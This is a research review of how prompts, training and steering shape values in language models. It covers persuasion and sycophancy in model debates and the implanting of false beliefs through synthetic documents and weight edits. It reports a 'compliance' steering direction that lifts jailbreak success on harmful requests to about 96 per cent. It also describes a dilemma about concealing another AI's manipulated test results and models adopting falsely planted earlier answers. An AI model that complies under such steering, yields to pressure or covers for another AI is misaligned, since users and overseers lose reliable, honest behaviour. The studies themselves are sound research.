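The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If activations had only two numbers, with **u** = (3, 1) and **p** = (2, 2), then **u** · **p** = 3×2 + 1×2 = 8 and **p** · **p** = 2×2 + 2×2 = 8. The fraction is 8/8 = 1, so the remainder is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), which is at right angles to **p** because 1×2 + (−1)×2 = 0. Removing **u** from **p** instead gives a fraction of 8/10 and a remainder of (−0.4, 1.2).

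Averaged over five languages, the full unprompted directions raised questionnaire scores by 1.74 points, but their remainders raised them by only 0.47. The full prompted directions raised scores by 2.21 points and their remainders by 1.62, nearly three quarters as much. Han and colleagues infer that a prompt adds something that unprompted expression lacks. The gap between the remainders was much smaller when Qwen2.5-7B answered in its own words and a judge model scored the answers out of ten, with gains of 0.48 and 0.52 points. Some of the prompted remainders' advantage on the questionnaire may therefore come from how a prompt affects the model's use of a rating scale, although in Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, the prompted remainder also had a larger effect in free answers.

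The part that the two directions share seems to represent what the values mean. In a plot of the shared parts for all ten values, the layout resembled Schwartz's circle, with benevolence near universalism. A plot of the differences between prompted and unprompted directions showed no such pattern. More of the model's individual processing units were aligned with the shared part than were specific to either condition. But an automated method for explaining what each unit responds to found a recognisable connection with values in only 5 to 9 per cent of the selected units.

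### Varied wording and general compliance

Steering with the unprompted directions produced more varied answers. In English, 36.2 per cent of the two-word sequences in these answers were distinct, compared with 34.2 per cent under the prompted directions. With the overlap removed, the figures were 40.2 and 20.3 per cent. For achievement, common words included "work" and "project" under the unprompted direction, and "achievement" and "goals" under the prompted one.

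The wording of the prompts accounts for some of the difference in variety, but probably not all of it. The original prompts named the value, which may have led the model to repeat the name. Han and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts that only described behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks and setting oneself demanding objectives. With these prompts, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences matched that of the unprompted directions, but other measures of variety recovered only in part.

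The researchers also subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart, which leaves (−1, 1) in the two-dimensional example. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, and their average accounted for between 48 and 68 per cent of the variation among them. They should have had little in common if a prompt merely strengthened each value separately. A comparison with directions that other researchers had derived from personality prompts fits this result. On a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are unrelated, the unprompted direction for power scored 0.03 against the one for altruism, and the prompted direction scored 0.23. Power and altruism have little to do with each other, so the common element is probably an instruction to adopt a character.

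Han and colleagues suspected that the average difference represents compliance with instructions in general, and tested this with harmful requests. They gave each model every request under nine system prompts that encouraged it to comply, and counted a success if it complied under at least one. On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 such requests, steering along the average difference raised the success rate from 13 to about 96 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 89 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

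The direction could produce the same result simply by suppressing refusals, as the researchers point out, so their tests on harmless tasks are better evidence of obedience. Steered models more often followed instructions about grammatical gender in translation. Steering hardly helped with strict formatting that the models seemed unable to produce anyway, so it apparently makes a model more likely to follow instructions it is already able to follow.

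Han and colleagues attribute this component mainly to training on human feedback, which rewards close attention to instructions. But their test on a base model suggests that some of the component exists before a model is trained as an assistant. When they extracted the direction from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and steered against it, compliance with harmful requests fell from 89 to 74 per cent, and it fell further with stronger steering.

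### A second way of valuing, or a value plus obedience

These results fit a single way of valuing plus obedience to the prompt better than they fit two separate ways of valuing. The prompted and unprompted directions share a part that reflects how values relate to one another, and the prompt adds a push that is much the same for every value. That push accounts for only about half to two thirds of the variation, so the prompt also adds something specific to each value.

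A prompted model and an unprompted one may share only knowledge of a value, so it would be a mistake to conclude that both hold the value and that the prompted one is also obeying an instruction. A novelist needs the same concept of cruelty to write a convincing villain as to condemn one. The researchers' term for the unprompted condition, "intrinsic", also suggests more than they measured. It means that no system prompt named a value when the model answered, which doesn't establish that the model would keep to the value elsewhere or under pressure.

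A prompted value can be sincere even if the model acts on it partly out of obedience. An employee may start checking safety equipment because the manager says so and also care whether anyone gets hurt. To separate these motives in a model, an experimenter could subtract the compliance direction from its activations while a value prompt is in force. If the model still favoured the value in its choices, something besides obedience would be helping to sustain it.

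### Prompting, training and both together

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with training in eight open models with 8 to 13 billion weights. Their 15 traits included empathy, honesty, justice and creativity, along with deception and violence to study the risks. For each trait, they searched existing collections of paired answers for pairs in which only one answer expressed it, then trained the model to prefer that answer, even if people had originally preferred the other. The sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

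The models then responded to 6,360 requests about political issues, such as one for an essay on environmental sustainability or a bad rap about fascism. The table gives the percentage of responses in which a labelling model found the intended trait, averaged over all 15 traits.

| Model | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
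| Mistral, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1, finished assistant | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, finished assistant | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral, finished assistant | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

The prompt alone had no effect on base models, presumably because they had not learned to treat prompts as instructions. In models that had already had some training as assistants, the prompt produced nearly all of the effect, and training added only three to six percentage points. In base models, prompting and training together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Training on pairs of chatbot answers may have taught these models to follow prompts as well as to favour a trait. Training a base model on honesty and then prompting it for humour would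 be one way to test this.

The table doesn't show that prompts are generally stronger than training. Arora and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and, for these results, kept the models fairly close to their starting points. When they loosened that restriction, the rate under combined prompting and training rose from 22 to 51 per cent for creativity and from 47 to 82 per cent for fairness. Unlike some developers' training texts, theirs didn't explain why a trait mattered. The measure may also favour prompts, because a model that has just read the word "justice" is likely to use it. Human annotators confirmed the intended trait in about 77 per cent of the training answers they checked, but in only 38 per cent of those for empathy.

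Inducing one trait also changed others, so creativity came with innovation, and justice with fairness. When the researchers tried to induce deception in models with assistant training, the most common traits in the responses were transparency and accountability, which suggests that the earlier training had a stronger effect. Models induced to be honest or empathetic refused more harmful requests than before. Models induced to be creative refused fewer, and their refusals fell more than those of models induced to be deceptive or violent.

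All 15 traits also made the models more likely to validate users' feelings and express empathy. Arora and colleagues describe this as greater sycophancy, though a model can be both warm and accurate, and scores on factual tests mostly changed little. They measured these side effects with prompting and training combined, so it is unclear which was responsible.

### When training makes a model harder to instruct

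Training can also weaken the effect of later prompts. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, which made 12 runs per model. They left questions about work and family out of the training to test whether the effects would carry over to new topics.

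The models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after only a small fraction of the first pass through the training questions. This preference carried over to the topics of work and family, and to answers in the models' own words. As training went on, the models became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt told them to. For example, a model trained towards individualism would give the individualist answer even when asked for the collectivist one.

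A default can become so one-sided partly because reinforcement learning can amplify a modest preference in the training data until the alternative almost disappears. Developers usually maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If one view receives Δ more reward than another, the best policy multiplies the original odds in favour of that view by e^(βΔ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model is evenly split and Δ is 0.5. With β at 2, the odds become about 2.7 to 1, and the favoured view appears 73 per cent of the time. With β at 10, the odds are about 148 to 1, and it appears more than 99 per cent of the time.

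This formula describes a model's default preferences, but a model with a strong default could in principle still switch sides on request. To find out why the models didn't, Dierking and colleagues described a perspective and asked which of the two answers expressed it. If a model could identify the answer but would not give it, it was failing to defer to the instruction. In most failures, though, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the view.

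The trained preference appears to pass two of the tests for holding a value, since it carries over to new topics and withstands a contrary instruction. But withstanding the instruction is poor evidence that these models hold the value, because they did so mostly when they could no longer recognise the collectivist answer. A committed individualist can normally recognise such an answer and decline to give it.

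The loss was also less permanent than it appeared. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training. By the end of training, the Llama models' ability to recognise and follow the opposing view was close to zero. Dierking and colleagues then trained these models briefly on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90 per cent on new questions, while the trained default largely survived. The recognition questions were worded like the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, its speed suggests that the models had lost access to the distinction between the two views without losing it altogether.

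Unlike commercial training, the training in this experiment pushed in one direction on one dimension at a time. As a remedy, Dierking and colleagues propose penalising a model when the mix of views in its answers departs from a target set by the developer. Their preliminary test covered only two settings with one 8-billion-parameter model.

Training can instead make models better at following whatever values a prompt supplies. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models with 7 to 32 billion weights to draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles and revise it if necessary. The lists varied from one example to the next, so a model could not succeed by learning one fixed set. On principles not used in training, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those from ordinary system prompting in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of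 comparisons. The method did not appear to damage the models' existing safety training, even when the supplied principles were harmful.

A model can be trained to apply principles that its prompt supplies. This is useful when, for example, a hospital and a bank want the same model to follow different rules. The training makes the model better at adopting a value given in the prompt, but doesn't teach it to keep that value once the prompt no longer includes it.

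### Larger models and consequential choices

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Han and colleagues repeated some of their work on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Steering had less effect there, raising questionnaire scores by 0.66 points with the unprompted directions and 1.07 with the prompted ones. They found across models that steering has less effect when a score is already high, so this result may not mean that larger models resist steering. The prompted component still produced extra compliance in the Qwen model. Dierking and colleagues studied a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, but OpenAI has not published its size, and outside researchers cannot examine its activations.

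There is even less evidence about conduct. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B as it played MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures players' power-seeking and ethical violations. The prompted direction for power increased power-seeking by 11.3 per cent and violations by 12.3 per cent, compared with 6.6 and 9.0 per cent for the unprompted one. The unprompted direction for benevolence reduced violations by 9.8 per cent, slightly more than the 7.5 per cent for the prompted one. Both kinds of direction can therefore affect a model's choices as well as its vocabulary.

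But steering changes a model's activations directly, which neither a system prompt nor a trained value does, and the choices had no effect outside the game. A closer comparison would take a prompted model and a trained one that express honesty equally often in text, and give both a task they will fail if they act honestly, for example by reporting an accounting error.

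## Models argued out of their stated views, and what they then do

An argument made in conversation can change a model's answer, even on a question where the model first took a clear side. It is harder to tell whether the model's decisions change too, because researchers have to give it something to decide and compare the decision with what it said.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it an activity that added a lot of text to its context, and asked the same question again. In some trials the model argued for ten rounds with another model that disagreed. In others it read a book or researched a topic on the web.

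### Ten rounds of argument

The arguments were about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. Language models wrote the dilemmas from 39 principles that the researchers took from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. In one dilemma, street artists want to stage a loud performance against surveillance but don't yet have permits for their loudspeakers and projectors. The city must either let them go ahead under supervision or enforce the rules. The safety queries were prompts that one model would answer and another would refuse, such as a request for a guide to giving presents to public officials under an imaginary law that allows it. The researchers chose dilemmas and queries on which the paired models disagreed, and ran each one three times.

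In debates, both models could argue in any way. In persuasion trials, one model tried to persuade the other using an assigned technique: presenting facts and research (information), linking its position to the other model's values (values), appealing to what most people do or expect (norms), telling stories about those affected (empathy), or citing respected figures who agree (elite cues).

The table shows how often each model changed sides, as a percentage of cases, after debate and after persuasion by information.

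| Model | Stated view, debate | Behaviour, debate | Stated view, information | Behaviour, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |

Information changed GPT-5's stated view most often, and appeals to values did so least often, in 60.8 per cent of cases. But when GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values moved its rating by 35.6 points on average and information by 29.4, so the most effective technique depends on the measure. Claude changed its stated view in 15.1 per cent of cases when its opponent cited respected figures and in 29.3 per cent when its opponent told stories.

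The difference between GPT-5 and Claude may come partly from their opponents. Claude often refused the safety queries, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful. If so, GPT-5's figures depend partly on how persuasive Claude was.

To measure behaviour on a dilemma, the researchers gave the model the role of decision-maker. In the street artist example, it played a city official and explained what it would decide, and another model judged which side the decision favoured. For political questions, the model acted through software tools. At a simulated border checkpoint, it could list applications, inspect them, and approve or deny entry. Denying an applicant without documents counted as support for stricter immigration controls. That inference is weak, because an officer who wanted more immigration might also turn away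 someone without papers.

GPT-5's and Claude's stated views changed early in the exchange, while their behaviour changed more as the rounds went on. The choice of technique made no detectable difference to their behaviour.

### Changes after reading

A model can also change its answers when nobody is trying to persuade it. Geng and colleagues gave models 14 political texts, seven leaning conservative and seven progressive, each cut off at 80,000 words. The models summarised the parts that captured the spirit of the text, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and rent control.

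On average, GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent of its answers, Claude 18.4 per cent and Grok 4 27.2 per cent. The conservative texts had larger effects. After Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, Grok changed 51.0 per cent of its answers and Claude 43.2 per cent, compared with 15.7 and 13.7 per cent after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The researchers attribute this to the models' progressive starting views, which left more room to move in a conservative direction. Web research changed fewer answers, only 1.7 per cent of GPT-5's and 10.8 per cent of Grok's. The research agents tended to collect short excerpts and summaries, so they had less of each text in context.

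The researchers then tested whether the models were responding to what the texts said about each issue. They took ten survey questions and three conservative texts, which together had changed Grok's answer in 90 per cent of cases. For each question, they blanked out up to 200 of the most closely related sentences. Grok still changed its answer in 83 to 90 per cent of cases. They conclude that a text's general outlook matters more than its information on a topic.

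Their other test makes that conclusion less certain. Grok changed its answer in 77 per cent of cases when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, and the rate was back to 90 per cent with the 50 most relevant. Either the outlook or a few relevant sentences was apparently enough to change its answer. A reader could also reasonably apply a general principle from Scruton to rent control, so a change without any direct argument on the topic need not be a failure of reasoning.

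### Answers that vary on repetition

Some answers would have changed with no argument at all, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Geng and colleagues report no condition in which a model simply answered the same question twice. If it picks one side of a dilemma with probability *p* each time, two independent answers will differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.85 this is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, which is close to the 24.9 per cent for Claude after debate. A model with a fairly clear preference could therefore produce Claude's result by chance. The expression is at most 0.5, when *p* is 0.5, so this kind of chance cannot explain GPT-5's 72.7 per cent.

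That limit assumes the first answer was typical of the model. If a dilemma entered the set because GPT-5 happened to give an unusual answer, its next answer would probably be the usual one, regardless of any argument in between. But the reading trials suggest GPT-5's answers are fairly stable, at least on political questions. It changed only one of 51 answers after reading Rawls, and 16 after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme.

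Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often models change their verdict when they judge the same dilemma again. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged each dilemma three times, choosing from five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". The models gave inconsistent verdicts in 8.3 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 4 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 13 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

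Adding a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as one reporting that everyone supported the narrator, changed 10.8 per cent of verdicts, not much more than repetition did. Retelling the same events in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's conventions, changed 24.3 per cent. Many of the changes were in cases without a clear culprit. Verdicts of "no one at fault" changed more than half the time, while those blaming the other person changed 8.9 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues deliberately used questions that divided their models, so repetition alone might have changed more answers in their study than it did across the Reddit dilemmas.

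### Persuasion, sycophancy or playing a part

A model that changes its answer may have been persuaded, may be sycophantic, or may be playing the role of a cooperative discussion partner. The new answer looks the same in each case, so researchers need to vary the preceding conversation to tell these apart.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons in which the user follows the model's answer with either a line of pressure or a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Some pressure lines only challenge the answer, such as "Are you sure?", while others state the opposite view. A model that changes its mind after "Are you sure?" has received no argument, so persuasion cannot explain the change.

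Another approach is to keep the view the same and change who is said to hold it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The researchers then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, described either as its own previous answer or as something that some people find reasonable. GPT-4o came to favour that position over its original one in 90 per cent of trials when the position was described as its own, and in 29 per cent when it was attributed to "some people". The newer models were harder to mislead, but still adopted a supposed earlier answer in 12 to 42 per cent of trials, even though a false report of what a model said earlier gives it no reason to think the view correct. In a follow-up with four models, much of the effect depended on the word "your".

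The same study found that models conceded more to views close to their own. They moved 30 to 50 per cent of the distance when an argument favoured a position one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when the position was at least four points away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness, as rated by a judge, explained little of this difference. An agent with good grounds for its view may reasonably need more convincing to move further, but it would also have to recognise a strong argument for a view far from its own.

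Repetition offers a stricter test, because the same argument should not count twice. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the argument would be if the view were right than if it were wrong. Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 4 that the city should stop the street artists, and an argument has a ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 4. Hearing the identical argument again adds no information, so the ratio is now 1 and the odds should stay at 3 to 4.

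*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) examined the effect of repeating the same context many times. The model's probabilities for its next word eventually stopped changing, by which point some answers had switched. Estimates based on the model's internal representations predicted well which answers would switch. Such estimates can forecast when a model will change its answer, but they can't show whether it now treats the new view as true or is only going along with it. Zhang and Chen's evidence of a common internal source for sycophancy and conformity has the same limitation.

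The exchanges in Geng's study were more substantial than a repeated sentence, and playing an assigned part does not easily explain their results. The debate prompt invited each model to argue that its own view was correct, so a model that followed its part closely would have kept its view. But the prompt also described a joint task, working out how best to respond to a user, and a cooperative model might concede to settle it. Simple agreeableness does not explain everything either, because narrators in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study received slightly more blame when they added that they had done nothing wrong. When one man said this about questioning his anxious girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, three of four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

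### Moral debate and the order of speaking

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. The researchers chose these dilemmas because human commenters disagreed about them. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The models were instructed to change their verdict if necessary, but not merely to reach agreement.

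GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only 3.1 per cent of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6 per cent against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28 to 41 per cent, depending on the opponent. These percentages understate how often Claude changed its verdict after a disagreement, because they include dilemmas on which the pair agreed in the first round. Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed in the first round on 33.9 per cent of dilemmas, and Claude changed its verdict on 28.2 per cent, or about five in six of those they disagreed on.

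Models sometimes changed their verdicts without ending in agreement with their opponents. Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2 per cent of dilemmas against GPT-4.1, but the two reached agreement after an initial dispute on only 29.0 per cent. So on at least 12 per cent of dilemmas, Gemini changed its verdict at some point and the debate still ended in disagreement.

GPT-4.1 was much more compliant when the models spoke in turn. If Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately on nearly 90 per cent of dilemmas, although the two agreed on only 66 per cent when they answered independently. If GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately on only about 40 per cent, fewer than when it could not see GPT-4.1's answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving it by 8.3, and that hearing it from another model earlier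 in the same round multiplied them by 9.2. For Claude, the second figure was 1.03, or practically no effect.

GPT-4.1 was the hardest of the three models to move after it had stated a position, and the easiest to influence before. If it were responding only to reasons, the order of speaking should have mattered much less. Its firmness in the simultaneous debates is therefore weak evidence that it had a firm moral view.

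The models' explanations also changed during debate. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. In debates that went from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values in the two models' explanations rose by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent where they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy and understanding. The new values may have persuaded the models to switch verdicts, or the models may have switched first and then given reasons to match. An experimenter could test this by showing a model the opponent's explanation without the verdict, or the verdict without the explanation.

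The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the prompt explicitly cast the models as debaters. A different prompt that gave agreement the same weight as correctness led all three models to change their verdicts more often, but not to agree more often. GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible.

### Words and deeds without persuasion

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour largely, though imperfectly, follow changes in stated belief. After debate, Claude's behaviour changed in 40.0 per cent of cases and its stated view in only 24.9 per cent. If both measures cover the same cases, its behaviour changed without a change in its stated view in at least 15 per cent of them. On the same assumption, GPT-5's stated view changed without a change in its behaviour in at least 29 per cent of cases after persuasion by information.

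The totals also give only loose bounds on how often a model's stated view and behaviour changed together. After debate, GPT-5 could have changed both in anywhere from none to 40.6 per cent of cases. After persuasion by information, it must have changed both in at least 16.0 per cent (72.7 + 43.3 − 100). Results for individual cases would give the exact figures.

Models' general statements about their values are a poor guide to their choices even when nobody has argued with them, so persuasion can't explain every mismatch. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared stated rankings with choices for 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care. They obtained the stated rankings by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, using 1,200 questions. They tested choices with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 situations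 in which an AI must pick between two actions. In one, it finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A labelling model identified the values behind each action. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the chosen action's values over the other's, and calculated a ranking from the wins, much as chess ratings are calculated.

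They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* values and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The correlation between stated and chosen rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. That 13-place difference accounts for about 0.25 (6 × 169 / 4,080) of each correlation's shortfall from 1. The stated rankings gave no useful indication of the choices, but with only 16 values, neither correlation is far enough below zero to show that the models choose the opposite of what they profess.

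Both measures rely on written answers. In AIRiskDilemmas, the model chooses what it would do in an imagined situation, with no real consequences. The gap may also reflect the difference between an abstract question and a detailed one. Someone might put privacy near the bottom of a list of values and still refuse to read a friend's diary. As evidence for using the choices as a measure, Chiu and colleagues found that they were more consistent across settings, such as healthcare and education, than the stated rankings were across differently worded questions.

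Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for a similar gap in the advice that models give. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants guidance. For each situation, they prompted a model to indicate whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. They then had it write the advice, either directly or after reasoning in four steps, and used two judge models to identify the values the advice expressed.

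GPT-4o's advice scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3. Reasoning first also lowered the scores of two smaller open models in a comparison on 500 situations, but it slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's score. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. Checking and rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

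The low scores somewhat exaggerate the inconsistency, because the measure treats silence about a value as neutrality. A model that says it would encourage security and then gives sensible advice that doesn't mention security counts as inconsistent. The result is still a reason not to take a model's reasoning as proof of what guides its decision. A model that has lost a debate might cite the winning argument at length and then give the same advice as before.

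The form of a question also affects a model's answer. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 55 per cent of verdicts differed when the model received a bare dilemma with no instruction to assign blame, and responses blaming the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent. Geng and colleagues' questions also varied in form, since they asked for stated views as a choice between two statements but often tested behaviour with an open decision. The fairest measure of persuasion would therefore compare how well a model's stated view and its decision matched on each item before and after the argument.

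### After the conversation

Geng and colleagues asked their final question straight after the exchange, so they did not test how long a change lasts once the conversation moves on to other subjects. Clearing the context removes the argument, so a model that changed its answer had accepted the new view only for that conversation, if at all.

A product that saves notes can bring the view back, and results from *Beyond Sycophancy* suggest how. When a model had adopted a planted position, the researchers gave it a fresh prompt that restated the position and argued for the model's original answer. GPT-4o still favoured the planted position in 26 per cent of these trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47 per cent, and Qwen 2.5, a small model, in 86 per cent. *Beyond Sycophancy* compares this to the way people defend a commitment, but the models had no memory of the earlier trial, so restating the position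 may explain much of the result. A saved note that the assistant had "concluded" something could have a similar effect, even if the assistant had only given in to an insistent user, or if the user had written the note.

### When a model should change its mind

Changing its answer often is not necessarily a fault in a model. If GPT-5 agreed to write the guide to giving officials presents and Claude pointed out that people could use it for bribery, most developers would want GPT-5 to reconsider. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make a similar distinction about their Reddit dilemmas. Retelling a story in the third person doesn't change the events, so the verdict should stay the same. But a narrator who adds that he had reacted this way before has given relevant information, and a different verdict may be right.

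*Beyond Sycophancy* proposes that a model's willingness to change its view should depend on the strength of the reasons, not on who holds the opposing view or how many do. The number of people who hold a view can be evidence for it if they reached it independently. In the study's group discussions, however, the peers were copies of the same model and the experimenters had assigned their positions, so their agreement was not evidence. Models that gave way to a unanimous group were wrong to do so if the size of the group swayed them, but not if the peers' arguments did.

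A model also has reason to be slower to act on an argument than to acknowledge its force. A bank clerk who can't find the flaw in a customer's story should still not release money without identification. A chatbot is more exposed, because someone who discovers an argument that works can reuse it in any number of new conversations. Some of the gap that Geng and colleagues found between words and behaviour could therefore be desirable, such as when a model concedes that it has no answer to an argument for a dangerous action but still refuses to take it.

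But a refusal does not show that the model has weighed the argument. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models on many reworded versions of a published scenario about insider trading. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which changed some of their answers in Geng's study, committed no violations in 27,000 trials. They may have a robust objection to insider trading, or training may have taught them to recognise this test and refuse. The paper's main study used new scenarios without a published right answer, which are better suited to telling these explanations apart.

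Training a model to be firmer can fail to produce the kind of firmness developers want. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for its moral arguments, as judged by the model's own standards. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3 per cent of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 per cent after. But when the model heard each side of a conflict separately, it still sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0 per cent, down from 45.3).

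Putting four examples in the untrained model's prompt worked better. When the researchers chose examples that showed the desired kind of judgment, the order of the options changed only 2.1 per cent of verdicts, and the rate of siding with the narrator fell to 26.8 per cent. Randomly chosen examples also reduced the effect of order, but they slightly raised the rate of siding with the narrator, to 48.8 per cent. Well-chosen examples can evidently draw better judgment from a model than it shows by default.

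To teach openness and resistance together, developers could train a model on matched conversations in which the same user defends the same view, once with a good argument and once with a bad one or mere insistence. They would reward the model for changing its answer only in response to the good argument. If every example rewarded it for keeping its answer, it might learn to ignore objections altogether, much as Dierking and colleagues' models became unable to recognise the opposing view. Someone would still have to decide which moral arguments are good, and reasonable people disagree about that. Developers could begin with flaws that anyone can check, such as an invented statistic or a false claim about what the model said earlier.

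## How deeply a model believes what it has been told

Moral questions rarely have an agreed answer, so when a model changes its view, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned something or just given in. False facts make a cleaner test because researchers can choose a claim that conflicts with what a model already knows, convey it by different methods, and see when the model's answers follow the claim and when they revert to its earlier knowledge. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, including the one about baking cakes at 450°F. They measured what they call belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining.

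### Measuring belief depth

The researchers tested whether a model used a claim by giving it practical tasks and rough calculations that depended on the claim, and by asking about consequences, such as heat safety rules in a commercial bakery. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. It set aside answers that could fit either, and the results exclude them.

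The researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns. They also gave the model a passage that assumed the claim and asked what was wrong with the passage.

For the internal measure, they trained a linear probe for truth on 200 general-knowledge questions. They counted an implanted claim as successful on a question only if the probe classified the new answer (450°F) as true and the old one (350°F) as false.

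The researchers sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
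| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. An inverse cube law would cut it to an eighth, which conflicts with much of the model's training data about planets and orbits.

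### Prompts, direct edits and documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of conveying the claims to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For prompting, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts for each claim, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which treats part of a model's weights as a store of associations and rewrites chosen ones. For example, it can change the temperature the model associates with "the optimal temperature for cake baking" from 350°F to 450°F. The third method was synthetic document training.

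The researchers also tested which features of the documents mattered. In one comparison, they kept the number of texts at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. A model trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well as models trained on more varied texts, but was much less likely to use the claim in related tasks. Variety probably helps because a model can learn to repeat a single description without connecting it to anything else, while recipes, oven manuals and trade news each require it to apply the same temperature to a different subject.

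Stating the claim plainly and consistently across the documents also helped. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less, and attributing them to well-known institutions made almost no difference. Claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. Generating the full set for one claim cost about $80.

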